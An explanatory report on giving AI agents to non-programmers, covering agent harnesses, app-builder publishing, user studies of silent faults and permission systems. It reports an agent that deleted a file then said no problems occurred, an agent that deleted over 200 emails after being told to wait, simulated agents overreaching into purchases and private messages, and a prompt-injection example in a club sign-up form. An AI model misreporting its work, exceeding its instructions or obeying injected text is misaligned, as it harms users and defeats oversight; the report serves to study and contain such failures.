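# Matching access to AI agents with what people who cannot program are able to understand and contain

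## AI agents and the people who use them without programming skills

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. A chatbot, by contrast, gives its user text, and the user decides what to do with it. Companies now sell agents to people who have never written a program, who use them to build and publish software and to act on their own files, email and accounts.

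A non-specialist here is a user without training in programming or software security, even if they are an expert in another field. One example is a hospital pharmacist who builds a stock-ordering tool. The pharmacist will see at once if the tool lists the wrong drug, but may have no way to tell that strangers can open the order history, and may not know how to block them after finding out. How much freedom to give an agent that works for such a person depends partly on how agents work and what they can access or change.

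### How an agent works

At the centre of an agent sits a large language model, a system that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send an email. It can only write a request for some other program to do so. That other program is the harness, which carries out the model's actions and applies limits to them. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, set out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and other products follow much the same steps:

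1. The user types a request. The harness adds general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call on, and a description of the folders and network connections open to it.
2. The model reads all of this. For a longer task it may first write a plan.
3. The model asks for an action, for example a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness carries it out, or first shows the user a permission prompt, which is a request to approve the action.
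4. The harness adds the result to the text and sends the whole back to the model.
5. The model asks for the next action in the light of that result, or writes a closing message, which hands control back to the user.

A single request can set off hundreds of these rounds. A non-specialist may read only the closing message, but Bolin points out that a software agent's main product is often the code it has written or changed on the machine. The message is the model's own account of its work and can be wrong. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In one case, an agent erased a file and immediately afterwards reported that no problems had occurred.

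The text that passes between harness and model also has a maximum length. When a conversation nears that maximum, the harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to that company's programming agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may drop out. A user who began by writing "never touch the accounts folder" may be relying on a rule that the summary left out. A limit in the harness does not depend on the model's text, but it may cover less than the user supposes. Codex, for instance, runs commands in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps them from reaching the rest of the computer or network. According to Bolin, that sandbox applies only to Codex's own command tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

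### What different agents can reach

An app builder is a hosted service, such as Lovable or Replit, that writes, runs and publishes an app from plain-language requests. Its agent works on the company's servers, where it can change the app's code and stored data. The finished app runs there too, and Lovable tells users that the site will keep serving visitors after they close the editor. The agent cannot access the user's own documents unless the user uploads or connects them. When something goes wrong, it tends to harm the people whose details the app holds.

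A local agent runs on the user's own computer and has the same access to its files as the user. Once the user starts Claude Code in a folder, it can work on everything in that folder and, with permission, on files elsewhere. Anthropic states that Claude Code can also run any command the user could run. A mistake harms the user first, typically through lost or overwritten files.

Everyday agents handle email, purchases and documents through accounts that the user connects to them. An agent with access to a mailbox can still do a great deal without access to the computer's disk, because the mailbox receives password-reset links for most of its owner's other accounts. Its actions also affect other people. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic notes that this does not work for actions on remote systems such as databases. Nor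 can a saved copy undo an email that has reached its recipient.

These categories overlap. Lovable's builder now connects to Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and the payment service Stripe, and Claude Code can operate a web browser. An employer that approves "an app builder" may not have intended to approve one linked to the company's mail system. The list of files, accounts and data an agent can reach is a better basis for approval than the product's category.

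### From a request to a public address

Suppose the secretary of a rowing club asks Lovable for a page where members can join, pay their subscription and update their address. The steps in this example follow Lovable's documentation.

The agent writes the page and sets up a database, an organised store of records, with one row for each member. It adds a login, which establishes who a visitor is. It also has to write the access control, which decides who may see or change which data. A sensible rule for the club would let each member see only their own row and the secretary see them all. Login and access control are easy to confuse, but an app can accept only the right password and still show every member the addresses of all the others. The secretary, testing the page with her own account, would see her own details and conclude that it works. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded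 Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) lists broken access control among the main kinds of serious fault in apps that agents have written.

To collect subscriptions, the app needs a secret key, a long password that identifies it to the club's payment service. Anyone who obtains the key may be able to act as the club. Lovable's *How to Publish* directs users to a protected store for such keys. If a key is in the part of the app that runs in visitors' browsers, any visitor who knows where to look can read it.

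Professional developers usually keep a test copy of an app, with made-up records, separate from the live copy that real people use. App-building services differ in whether they offer this separation. According to Replit's *Development and production*, a published app can have its own database while the editor uses another, so later experiments do not directly change live data. Lovable offered a similar split as a trial feature but is withdrawing it in October 2026 (its *Migration guide* gives the 5th, and another version from Lovable gives the 23rd). After that, each project on Lovable's built-in system will have one database, so the user will be building with the same data the published app uses.

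Instead of the split, Lovable offers drafts, which are versions of the app that the user can try before publishing. Its accounts of them conflict. According to the guide, a draft has no second database, but according to a product update, drafts come with example data and leave the live app unchanged until the user accepts them. The difference matters to the club because, without separate data, a request such as "clear out the old test members" would change the real list.

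Publishing an app to the internet takes two clicks in Lovable. The first opens a dialog that suggests an address and runs a quick security scan, which includes a check of the database's access rules. The second puts a copy of the app online. By default, the scan's findings do not block publication. If critical ones remain, the secretary may see another dialog with options to review them, ask Lovable to try to fix them, or "Publish anyway".

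She also chooses who can visit the site. On the free plan, she can open it to anyone with the address or only to people she invites. Lovable's *Project visibility* stresses that this setting is separate from the one that controls who can open the project in the editor. Anyone may therefore be able to visit the site even if nobody else can edit the project. Replit's *Who can access your app* describes a similar choice and adds the option of a password.

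Once strangers can type into the form, they can also attempt prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that an agent will read, in the hope that the agent will obey them. For example, an applicant could write in the comments box that the membership list should be sent to a certain email address. If the secretary later asks an agent with access to her mailbox to go through the new applications, the model receives the applicant's words and her request as the same kind of text, and may act on both. Zhong and colleagues counted prompt injection as a cause in 21 of their 290 reports, where the hostile text was in project files, web pages and similar material.

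### The origin and scale of vibe coding

In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote a post about what he called "vibe coding". He described accepting every change the AI proposed without reading it, and pasting error messages back in until the errors went away. Karpathy is an accomplished programmer and thought the method not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. The term now covers any building of software by describing it to an AI system and accepting the code with little or no reading, and many of the people who work this way cannot read the code.

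Lovable, which launched in November 2024, gives some idea of the scale of use. *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round* (Çıtak, 2025) reported 100,000 new products a day, based on remarks by the company's chief executive, Anton Osika. Deng and colleagues put Lovable at more than eight million users and over 100,000 new apps a day as of early 2026, close enough to Osika's figures that they may have been based on them. Later announcements count projects, of which users had created more than 60 million by August 2026, according to Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026). *How did Lovable grow so fast?*, which Verna, the company's head of growth, wrote as it turned two, gives 1.2 million new projects a week, or about 170,000 a day, and more than a billion monthly visits to the apps.

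Most people who build software with Lovable do not work as developers, according to the company's own figures. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), which draws on usage data and a user survey, reports that 80% of builders describe their roles as non-technical and nearly two-thirds come from outside the technology industry. They make staff-management systems, customer databases and online shops, which almost always hold other people's personal details. Job titles are only a rough guide to skill, and some founders and designers can program, so 80% is better read as an upper estimate of the share who cannot.

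Many projects never reach the public. Deng and colleagues collected 8,695 web apps that Claude Code or Lovable had written almost entirely, and found working public addresses for 984 of them, about 11%. If the same share of Lovable's 1.2 million weekly projects went public, about 136,000 new public apps would appear every week. This estimate is shaky because the sample came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and excluded small and poorly documented projects. Lovable's ordinary users may publish at a very different rate. Even a rate several times lower would still mean thousands of new public apps a week.

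### Understanding a failure and containing it

How much harm a failure does depends on how well people can understand and contain it. Understanding a failure means noticing that something has gone wrong, or could, and knowing what it means for the people affected. Containing it means keeping the damage small, either by limiting what the agent can reach or by stopping it and reversing what it did. Zhong and colleagues drew a similar distinction from their reports of damaged files. They describe an information gap, where users could not tell what an agent's commands did, and a control gap, where users could neither prevent the effects nor recover from them.

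Users can sometimes contain a failure they don't understand. Suppose a club secretary asks Lovable for a new colour scheme and the sign-up form starts showing other members' details. She may not know why, but she can take the site offline, since anyone who can publish a Lovable project can also unpublish it. This stops further exposure, though it doesn't retrieve what visitors have already copied. If she instead asks an email agent to send the minutes to the committee and it sends the full membership list to every member, she will understand the failure completely within seconds but can do almost nothing about it.

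The file reports show some signs of the same split between noticing harm and being able to undo it. Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this could be determined, and that recovery was impossible in 40% of the cases where recoverability could be determined. People rarely report losses they haven't noticed, so the 83% figure probably overstates how often users notice. Many of the reports also came from sites for software developers, which suggests that programming skill alone is not enough to contain an agent.

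Understanding an agent's work takes training, and few club secretaries will get that training for the sake of a membership page. But other people can supply much of the containment, for example by building a harness that keeps earlier versions of every file. A Claude Code user can undo an edit by pressing a key twice, without knowing what was wrong with it. Undo helps little with a silent failure, a fault that leaves the result looking finished and working, because the user has no reason to use it.

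### Accidents and deliberate misuse

The secretary means no harm, and the failures described so far are accidents from her point of view. A person who asks an agent to write malicious software presents a different problem, and a vendor can train its model to refuse that request. Refusal would not help the secretary, because her request is innocent and the fault lies in how the agent carries it out. Prompt injection is also an accident from the user's point of view, even though someone else intends the damage. Zhong and colleagues made a similar distinction when they excluded reports in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

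### Who sets access

An access level is the set of actions, data and audiences permitted for a given user and project. The vendor sets the initial level through its defaults, which matter most for users who do not know that a setting exists. By default, for example, Lovable lets people publish despite critical findings.

Employers can be stricter. On Lovable's Enterprise plan, an administrator can require approval before an app goes public or connects to another service, and can block publication altogether. None of these policies stops an employee from taking a live app offline. Anthropic also lets organisations set policies for Claude Code that override individual preferences. A school that provides the accounts and devices is in much the same position with its pupils as an employer is with its staff.

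App stores control what they distribute, but Lovable publishes apps to a web address, so they reach the public without going through Apple's or Google's store unless their maker repackages them. The state can impose legal duties on all of these parties, and the user decides whatever the others leave open.

Most of these parties are absent in the rowing club's case. The secretary works from home on a free plan. No administrator oversees her work, and no app store reviews her page before it is published. She relies on the vendor's defaults and her own judgement, subject to whatever the law requires of a club that keeps its members' addresses.

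## Finding out which failures a user can notice

The secretary's judgement protects the club only from faults that she notices. She will notice at once if a page fails to load, but probably not if a page shows a member a thank-you message for paying and then records the wrong amount. Anyone deciding how much access she should have needs some idea of which faults she would catch, and asking her is not a reliable way to find out.

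### Faults that leave an app looking finished

In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in generated apps by building four small web apps with each of three systems: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable. They took each app through four rounds of requests and compared the results with expectations they had written beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, and every system produced at least one. Lovable's conference scheduler lost its speaker list whenever the user reloaded the page. All three systems built image galleries that saved a favourite by its position on the page, so different pictures were marked as favourites after a reload. When a later request allowed several speakers in the same slot, all three also dropped the rule that a speaker could fill only one slot.

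A person who cannot read code could find any of these faults by using the app, if they thought to try the right thing. Asking an AI model to look for faults helps, but when Vir and colleagues planted 30 faults in four apps, the best of the three models they tried missed four. Their own checking tool flagged all 30, but someone must first specify what each button should change, and only 11 of the 23 failures they had seen earlier could be described that way.

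Wrong numbers are harder to spot than missing data. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) tested AI-written programs for safety calculations on building sites, such as how much weight a scaffold can carry. He sent 150 requests to each of three models, in the voices of a safety manager, a foreman and a site worker. Of the 450 resulting programs, 384 ran without crashing, and 174 of those (45.3%) broke US workplace-safety rules. If a program uses a safety factor of two where the rules require four, it prints a scaffold limit twice as high as it should be, and the output looks normal.

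The 45.3% comes from three models that were small and cheap even when they were new: GPT-4o-Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. It is not a failure rate for current agents. Each model had a single attempt, whereas an agent can run its program and correct it. The requests in the worker's voice also left out necessary numbers on purpose, and Uddin told the models to fill in realistic values for anything missing, so some of the errors came from the set-up. An AI model wrote the requests, and another copy of it graded the programs. Two software developers regraded 90 of the programs and largely agreed, but they were not safety engineers.

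One comparison within the study depends less on the age of the models. GPT-4o-Mini's programs ran most often (94.7% of the time), but those that ran were also wrong most often (56.3%). Claude 3.5 Haiku's programs ran only 68% of the time, and 35.3% of those that ran were wrong. The fact that a program runs is therefore poor evidence that its answers are right. Uddin did not have anyone use the programs, so his figures do not show how many of the errors a safety manager would have caught.

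### An experiment with planted faults

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues measured how often people catch such faults in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). They analysed results from 36 people aged 19 to 35 who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python. Each person completed six short tasks with an agent, such as working out members' bills or building class lists from attendance records.

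The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent failure and one with a visible failure. Every task had an automatic check, which passed the correct program and the silent failure but rejected the visible failure with a comment explaining the problem. The researchers warned participants that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, try their own examples and question the agent. They moved on once the check passed and they were satisfied.

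Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent failures with a usable result, or 39%. The rate varied a good deal between groups, some of them very small:

| Group or situation | Silent failures resolved | Size of group |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 27.8% | 36 tasks |
| Second round | 51.4% | 35 tasks |
| Beginners | 16.7% | 6 people |
| Intermediate programmers | 39.1% | 23 people |
| Advanced programmers | 57.1% | 7 people |
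| Directly after a visible failure | 50% | 24 tasks, 12 people |
| After a visible failure and then one correct task | 9.1% | 11 tasks, 6 people |

The six beginners encountered a total of twelve silent failures and resolved two, or 17%. One more success would have raised their rate to 25%. The overall link between skill and success was moderate and only just statistically significant, so skill probably helps, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

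Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. In the second round, participants checked no more often, but they chose better checks and recognised the fault in 54.3% of tasks, up from 30.6%. No comparison group went without the feedback, so the improvement may have come from learning about their own misses, from practice, or from both.

The drop from 50% to 9.1% suggests that a visible failure makes people careful only until the agent next gets something right. Dissanayake and colleagues call this only suggestive, because the 9.1% comes from six people. Across all the tasks, participants did about equally well on silent failures that came before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%). If the effect is real, a user who has had a week of good results is less likely to catch the agent's next fault than one who saw an error message this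 morning.

### Where the checking went wrong

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants checked the agent's work at least once beyond the automatic check, but many of their checks could not have exposed the fault.

In the billing task, for example, the agent's program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this error, because the balance should then be zero. Running the supplied example again or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

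In 23 tasks, participants ran only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. In 40, they tested something specific to the task, and in 35 of those the output revealed the fault. Participants overlooked what the output meant in five of these 35. One participant who had relied on the automatic check and some test cases said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

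People's success depended heavily on the fault. Nine of twelve resolved the ignored refund, but only one of twelve resolved the fault in a program that merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. A well-chosen example would expose any of the six silent failures without the user having to read code. This is encouraging for people who cannot program, because choosing the example takes knowledge of the subject more than of programming. A club treasurer knows that members sometimes get refunds, and a pharmacist knows which two drugs have similar names, but they still have to think of using that knowledge to test the program.

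### How much users understand of what the agent built

A user who knows how an app works has a better chance of guessing where it might fail. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that knowledge remains when an agent writes the code. They recruited 59 computer science students and analysed the results of the 54 who passed attention checks. Each student built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that offered only short, general snippets, so those students had to write most of the code themselves.

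The students with the agent completed more of the game and worked faster, but they knew less about the result. Asked which of two equivalent pieces of code was in their own program, they were right 59% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. The chatbot group was right 96% of the time. The students with the agent also scored lower on questions about what a piece of code was for (63% compared with 86%).

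The groups each scored about 75% on questions about how the website would change if someone altered part of the code. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still understand how their site behaves. The second explanation would be good news for non-specialists, who know an app only by its behaviour, but every student in the study could program.

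*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports a survey of students nearing the end of a software degree, who had worked in pairs for a week to build an application with agents. Of the 36 students, 33 responded. While 61% believed they could write instructions that got the agent to produce what they wanted, only 36% believed they could assess whether its code was correct. They had read a median of 30% of the code before saving it to the project, and 55% said they could not modify it without the agent. These figures may be worse than for ordinary projects because the assignment required 100,000 lines of code, which left little time for reading.

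In the same survey, 58% of respondents believed they could notice when the agent departed from what they wanted. One student said the tests kept passing and the features seemed to progress while parts of the specification were missing. The survey did not test whether respondents who believed they could notice such departures were right.

Experienced developers supervise agents much more closely. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 of them at work and surveyed another 99. Nine of the 13 were working in their own area and reviewed every change the agent made. Three were working in an unfamiliar area and did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and the program's output with suspicion. Two of these three refused to let the agent install extra software.

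Those three come closest to showing how someone might supervise an agent without reading its code. Anyone can use part of their method. One of them always reviewed the agent's plan before work began to make sure they could test each part, and a non-specialist can ask for work in small steps with something to try after each. Their sense of what looks suspicious is harder to copy. A club secretary, for example, has no obvious reason to refuse a request to install a software package.

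### Why confidence and experience are poor substitutes for a test

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, an employer would have learned very little from the easiest test of a user, which is to ask how sure they are that the result works. Participants failed to resolve 43 silent failures, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence barely changed between rounds, from 4.17 to 4.09, although everyone had seen their first results by then. Average confidence was 4.08 on the fault that only one person in twelve resolved. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

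In contrast, Balepur and colleagues found that students who gave higher ratings to their understanding of their own code also scored higher on comprehension questions. The ratings explained about a third of the variation in scores. The two findings are compatible, because a person can know roughly how well they understand a program and still be wrong about whether it has a fault. A user who says "I couldn't check this" is probably right, but a program still needs to be tested even when the user is sure it's fine.

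Time spent with agents is not a much better measure. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and success at resolving silent failures, although with 36 people they could have missed a modest one. When Pinto and colleagues compared the two members of each pair, the member who had saved more of the work to the project felt more strongly that the code was theirs but did not report knowing it any better.

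An employee's finished apps can also mislead an employer, because they may reflect the agent's ability rather than the employee's. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users who knew little about web programming completed as much of the game as those who knew a lot. The two groups differed only on questions about how the code worked.

### Evidence from people who cannot program

All of the experiments above used people with some programming skill. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) offers the best comparison with people who have none. It surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. The groups had similar opinions about the strengths and weaknesses of AI-written code but differed in what they did about them. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who reported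 never checking were non-developers. Less experienced users were more likely to respond to a fault by asking the AI again than by looking for the cause.

If non-developers already know that the code may be faulty, another general warning will probably achieve little. They need to know what to try. However, this is an inference from what people said they did, which Fawzy and colleagues did not observe.

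The questionnaire was based on *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of blogs, forums and reports that collected 518 first-hand accounts from 101 sources. The review describes people who skipped testing, left the checking to the AI, and could build an app but not find out why it had stopped working. People tend to write about striking experiences, so the accounts show that these things happen but not how often.

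*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes one success in some detail. A woman from an educational management programme, with no software background, wrote a specification, had Google's tool build the app, tested it and got the faults she found corrected, all in Romanian. The tool made significant mistakes. Her case shows that a non-specialist can find real faults and get them fixed. Nobody had planted a known number of faults, so the study cannot show how many she missed.

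None of these three works measures how many faults people who cannot program find. Fawzy and colleagues cite earlier research in which untrained users often failed to detect errors in AI-written code even after an explicit warning, which fits the low rate of 16.7% among the six beginners. But those beginners could read and write simple programs, so the figure can't be applied to people who have never seen code.

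The rate for a non-specialist could be lower, because they cannot inspect the code when an example gives a strange result. It could also be higher, because they would be checking an app with visible screens about a subject they know, rather than a short program about someone else's gym classes. The overconfidence seems more likely than the percentages to apply to non-specialists, because nothing in these studies suggests that people judge their own work better when they know less about it. Because the rate is so uncertain, testing the user in question makes more sense than assuming a rate for non-specialists in general.

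### Testing a user with planted faults

A test can copy the experiment's design. The examiner gives the user a practice app with made-up records and a short written list of what it should do. Some features work and others contain a planted fault. The user tries the app in any way they like and says which features are wrong. An employer or school would need someone who can program to prepare the app once, and many people could then take the test. A vendor could offer the test to users who, like the rowing-club secretary, have no organisation to provide it.

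Five faults for a rowing-club app might look like this:

| Planted fault | What the user sees | What exposes it | Adapted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app ignores refunds | A normal-looking balance | Entering a payment and an equal refund, which should leave zero | Dissanayake and colleagues |
| A member of two crews appears in only one | Two tidy crew lists | Adding one person to both crews and reading both lists | Dissanayake and colleagues |
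| New members disappear after a reload | The new name in the list | Reloading the page | Vir and colleagues |
| A discount code has no effect | The message "Discount applied!" | Comparing the total before and after | Vir and colleagues |
| A new feature cancels an old rule | The new feature working | Trying to book one boat twice for the same hour | Vir and colleagues |

Users should get credit for describing a fault correctly even if they cannot repair it, because a user who recognises a fault can stop using the feature and ask for help. In the experiment, participants recognised four faults that they then failed to fix.

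The working features matter as much as the faulty ones, because without them a user could pass by calling everything broken. If people relax after a success, a fault that follows two or three working features also imitates ordinary use better than five faults in a row. Even so, scores will probably overstate what the user would notice in ordinary use. One participant in the experiment began looking for traps after learning of a missed fault, and people who know they are being tested have the same reason to be suspicious.

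Suppose the pass mark is three faults out of five. If a user has the same chance *p* of finding each fault, and finding one does not affect the next, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of finding exactly three, four or five:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For someone who finds 57% of faults, like the advanced programmers, these three terms are about 34%, 23% and 6%, so the chance of passing is 63%. For someone who finds 17%, like the beginners, it is about 4%. The test is therefore good at stopping people who notice little, but it also fails more than a third of those at the advanced level. Other designs strike a different balance:

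| Faults planted | Pass mark | Chance of passing at 57% detection | Chance of passing at 17% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 89% | 20% |
| 5 | 3 | 63% | 4% |
| 10 | 5 | 78% | 2% |

A test with ten faults and a pass mark of five distinguishes between the two users better than a test with five faults, but it takes longer. Participants in the experiment spent roughly six to eleven minutes on each silent failure, so ten faults and a few working features would take most of a morning. An organisation could start with five faults and give a second set to anyone who finds two.

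The faults differ in difficulty, which the calculation ignores. If all five were as easy as the ignored refund, which 75% of participants resolved, an average participant would have a 90% chance of passing. If all five were as hard as the merged classes, which 8% resolved, the chance would be below 1%. The examiner should therefore try the faults on several people first and keep a mixture of easy and hard ones. Someone who finds 57% of faults can pass but still misses 43% of them, and a pass does not show that someone can notice kinds of fault the test left out.

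### Asking about data and practising recovery

Some important facts about an app, such as whether members can see each other's addresses, do not show up as faults on the screen. Security faults need their own check before publication, but a few questions will show whether the secretary knows what she is responsible for:

- What personal details does the app keep?
- Who can see them, and who can change them?
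- Does the app send any of them to another company, such as a payment service?
- What happens to a member's details when she deletes that member?

Someone must check the answers against what the app does, because a fluent wrong answer is easy to accept. Where possible, the user should demonstrate the answer. To show that members see only their own details, the secretary could log in as a made-up member and try to open somebody else's record. "I don't know" is also a useful answer, because it shows where she needs help before real people's details go into the app.

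The last part of the test, also on a practice copy, is a drill in stopping the agent and restoring data. The examiner has the agent start a long task and tells the user that it is damaging the membership list. The user has to stop the agent, take the app offline, and confirm from another device that visitors can no longer open it. The user then has to restore the earlier list and check that it contains the right names, because restoring an earlier version of an app's code does not necessarily restore its records.

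Less research supports the drill than the planted faults. None of the experiments described here asked participants to stop an agent in the middle of a task or to recover lost data. The support comes from reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, in which users usually noticed the damage at once but often could not reverse it. A user who fails the drill at least discovers the problem on a copy. Failure may also reflect the product more than the user. If most people cannot find the control that takes an app offline, the vendor should move it.

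## Deciding who approves the agent's actions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but in her real inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her messages ordering it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer running it.

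Barrientos reports in *Meta AI Safety Expert Loses Control of Her Own AI Agent* that the harness lost Yue's instruction when it summarised the conversation. If the harness had held every deletion until she approved it, losing the instruction would not have mattered. Yue works on AI safety, so a club secretary is unlikely to do better by wording instructions more carefully.

### Three ways to hold back an action

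Suppose the rowing club's secretary has an agent that handles the club's mailbox, and the agent is about to email a member about an unpaid subscription.

With a permission prompt for every action, the agent sends the email only if she allows it. She can judge each action as it comes up, but she has to do so even when the agent only needs to look up a date in the calendar.

With standing rules, she decides in advance whether the harness should allow a kind of action, forbid it, or ask her each time. The harness has to recognise which kind each action is, and it can get this wrong. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a system in which an AI model sorts an agent's tools by their likely consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation with 120 tools, rules that forbade a kind of action failed to stop 14% of the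 tools they should have covered and stopped 4% that they should have left alone.

With automated review, a second AI model decides whether an action may proceed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this in the company's programming agent. Reading files and editing those in the project folder need no review. For most other actions, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the requested action. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to a bad decision. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever was flagged. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user.

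A reviewer can also hand doubtful actions to the user instead of blocking them. The secretary then sees fewer prompts, but she still makes the hardest decisions.

### What 113 people allowed an agent to do

Yan compared the three arrangements in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, a trip to the airport and travel plans. Eleven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request. The assistant tried to buy travel insurance and an airport lounge pass, phone the airport, delete an old timesheet, post publicly about the trip, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

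Every participant saw the same plain-language descriptions, which included the amount, recipient or data involved. People in the standing-rules group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. In the automated-review group, an AI model approved eight of the actions and passed ten to the user.

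| | Prompt for every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than a prompt for every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first gap remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. These figures include people Yan added to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended. Among the 94 people from the original assignment, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

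Even with the best arrangement, a prompt for every action, people approved 96 of 238 overreach actions, or 40%. Thirty of these approvals were for a harmless phone call to the airport, which nearly everyone allowed, and without it the figure falls to 32%. Participants also had no money or private messages of their own at stake, and some may have thought the insurance was a good idea. The 40% therefore measures how often people let an agent exceed its task, and the rate of real damage would be lower. Still, 12 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant read private messages that it did not need.

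### Why standing rules gave less protection

Participants mostly used their rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for every rule. When asked, they usually approved the action. Of the 148 overreach actions carried out under standing rules, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

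When prompted, the standing-rules group approved 67% of overreach, compared with 40% among people who saw a prompt for every action. Part of this difference could come from who was answering, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a kind of action no longer saw prompts about it. But when the total includes overreach blocked by "never" rules, 60% of the overreach in the standing-rules group still went ahead. Yan's data don't show why people became more willing to approve. They may have felt they had already dealt with permissions when they wrote the rules.

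Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions, but their answers poorly predicted what they did later. In 56 cases, someone answered "never" but then set an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases they approved the action. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's satisfaction with a permission system is weak evidence of how well it protects them.

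None of the necessary actions involved reading private data, yet 23 of the 35 people in the standing-rules group chose "ask" as their rule for it and only ten chose "never". Yan's counts imply that if all 35 had chosen "never" and made their other decisions the same way, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach, the same share as the automated-review group. A "never" rule for spending, however, would have stopped the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. Yan suggests narrower rules for such cases, based on details like the recipient or the amount.

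The experiment lasted about 11 minutes per person. Over months of use, writing rules once could save much more time than it did here. People might also learn to write better rules, or they might grow careless about the remaining prompts.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and an earlier Anthropic article reported 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless.

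To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the automated review it was comparing with these testers. The testers were also working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they might have been more careful on their own computers. Low stakes don't explain the drop within sessions as easily, since the stakes were equally low throughout.

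Yan's participants did much better and refused 60% of overreach when they saw every prompt. They read descriptions in everyday language, while Anthropic's testers read commands. They also answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which were overreach, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. The studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much the wording helped.

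Professional experience does not prevent people from tiring of permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about these requests. Of those who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed, and about a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and people tend to overrate their diligence. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

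Tired users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have disabled permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks disabled. An employer who chooses a prompt for every action may therefore end up with no approval step, unless an administrator locks the setting.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern what the user wants built rather than safety. But a non-specialist can read a plan before the agent has changed anything. If the secretary sees "email all 140 members" in a plan, she can correct it before any emails go out.

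### How often automated review is wrong

In the study with paid testers, Anthropic's automated review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The review stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that the review had allowed.

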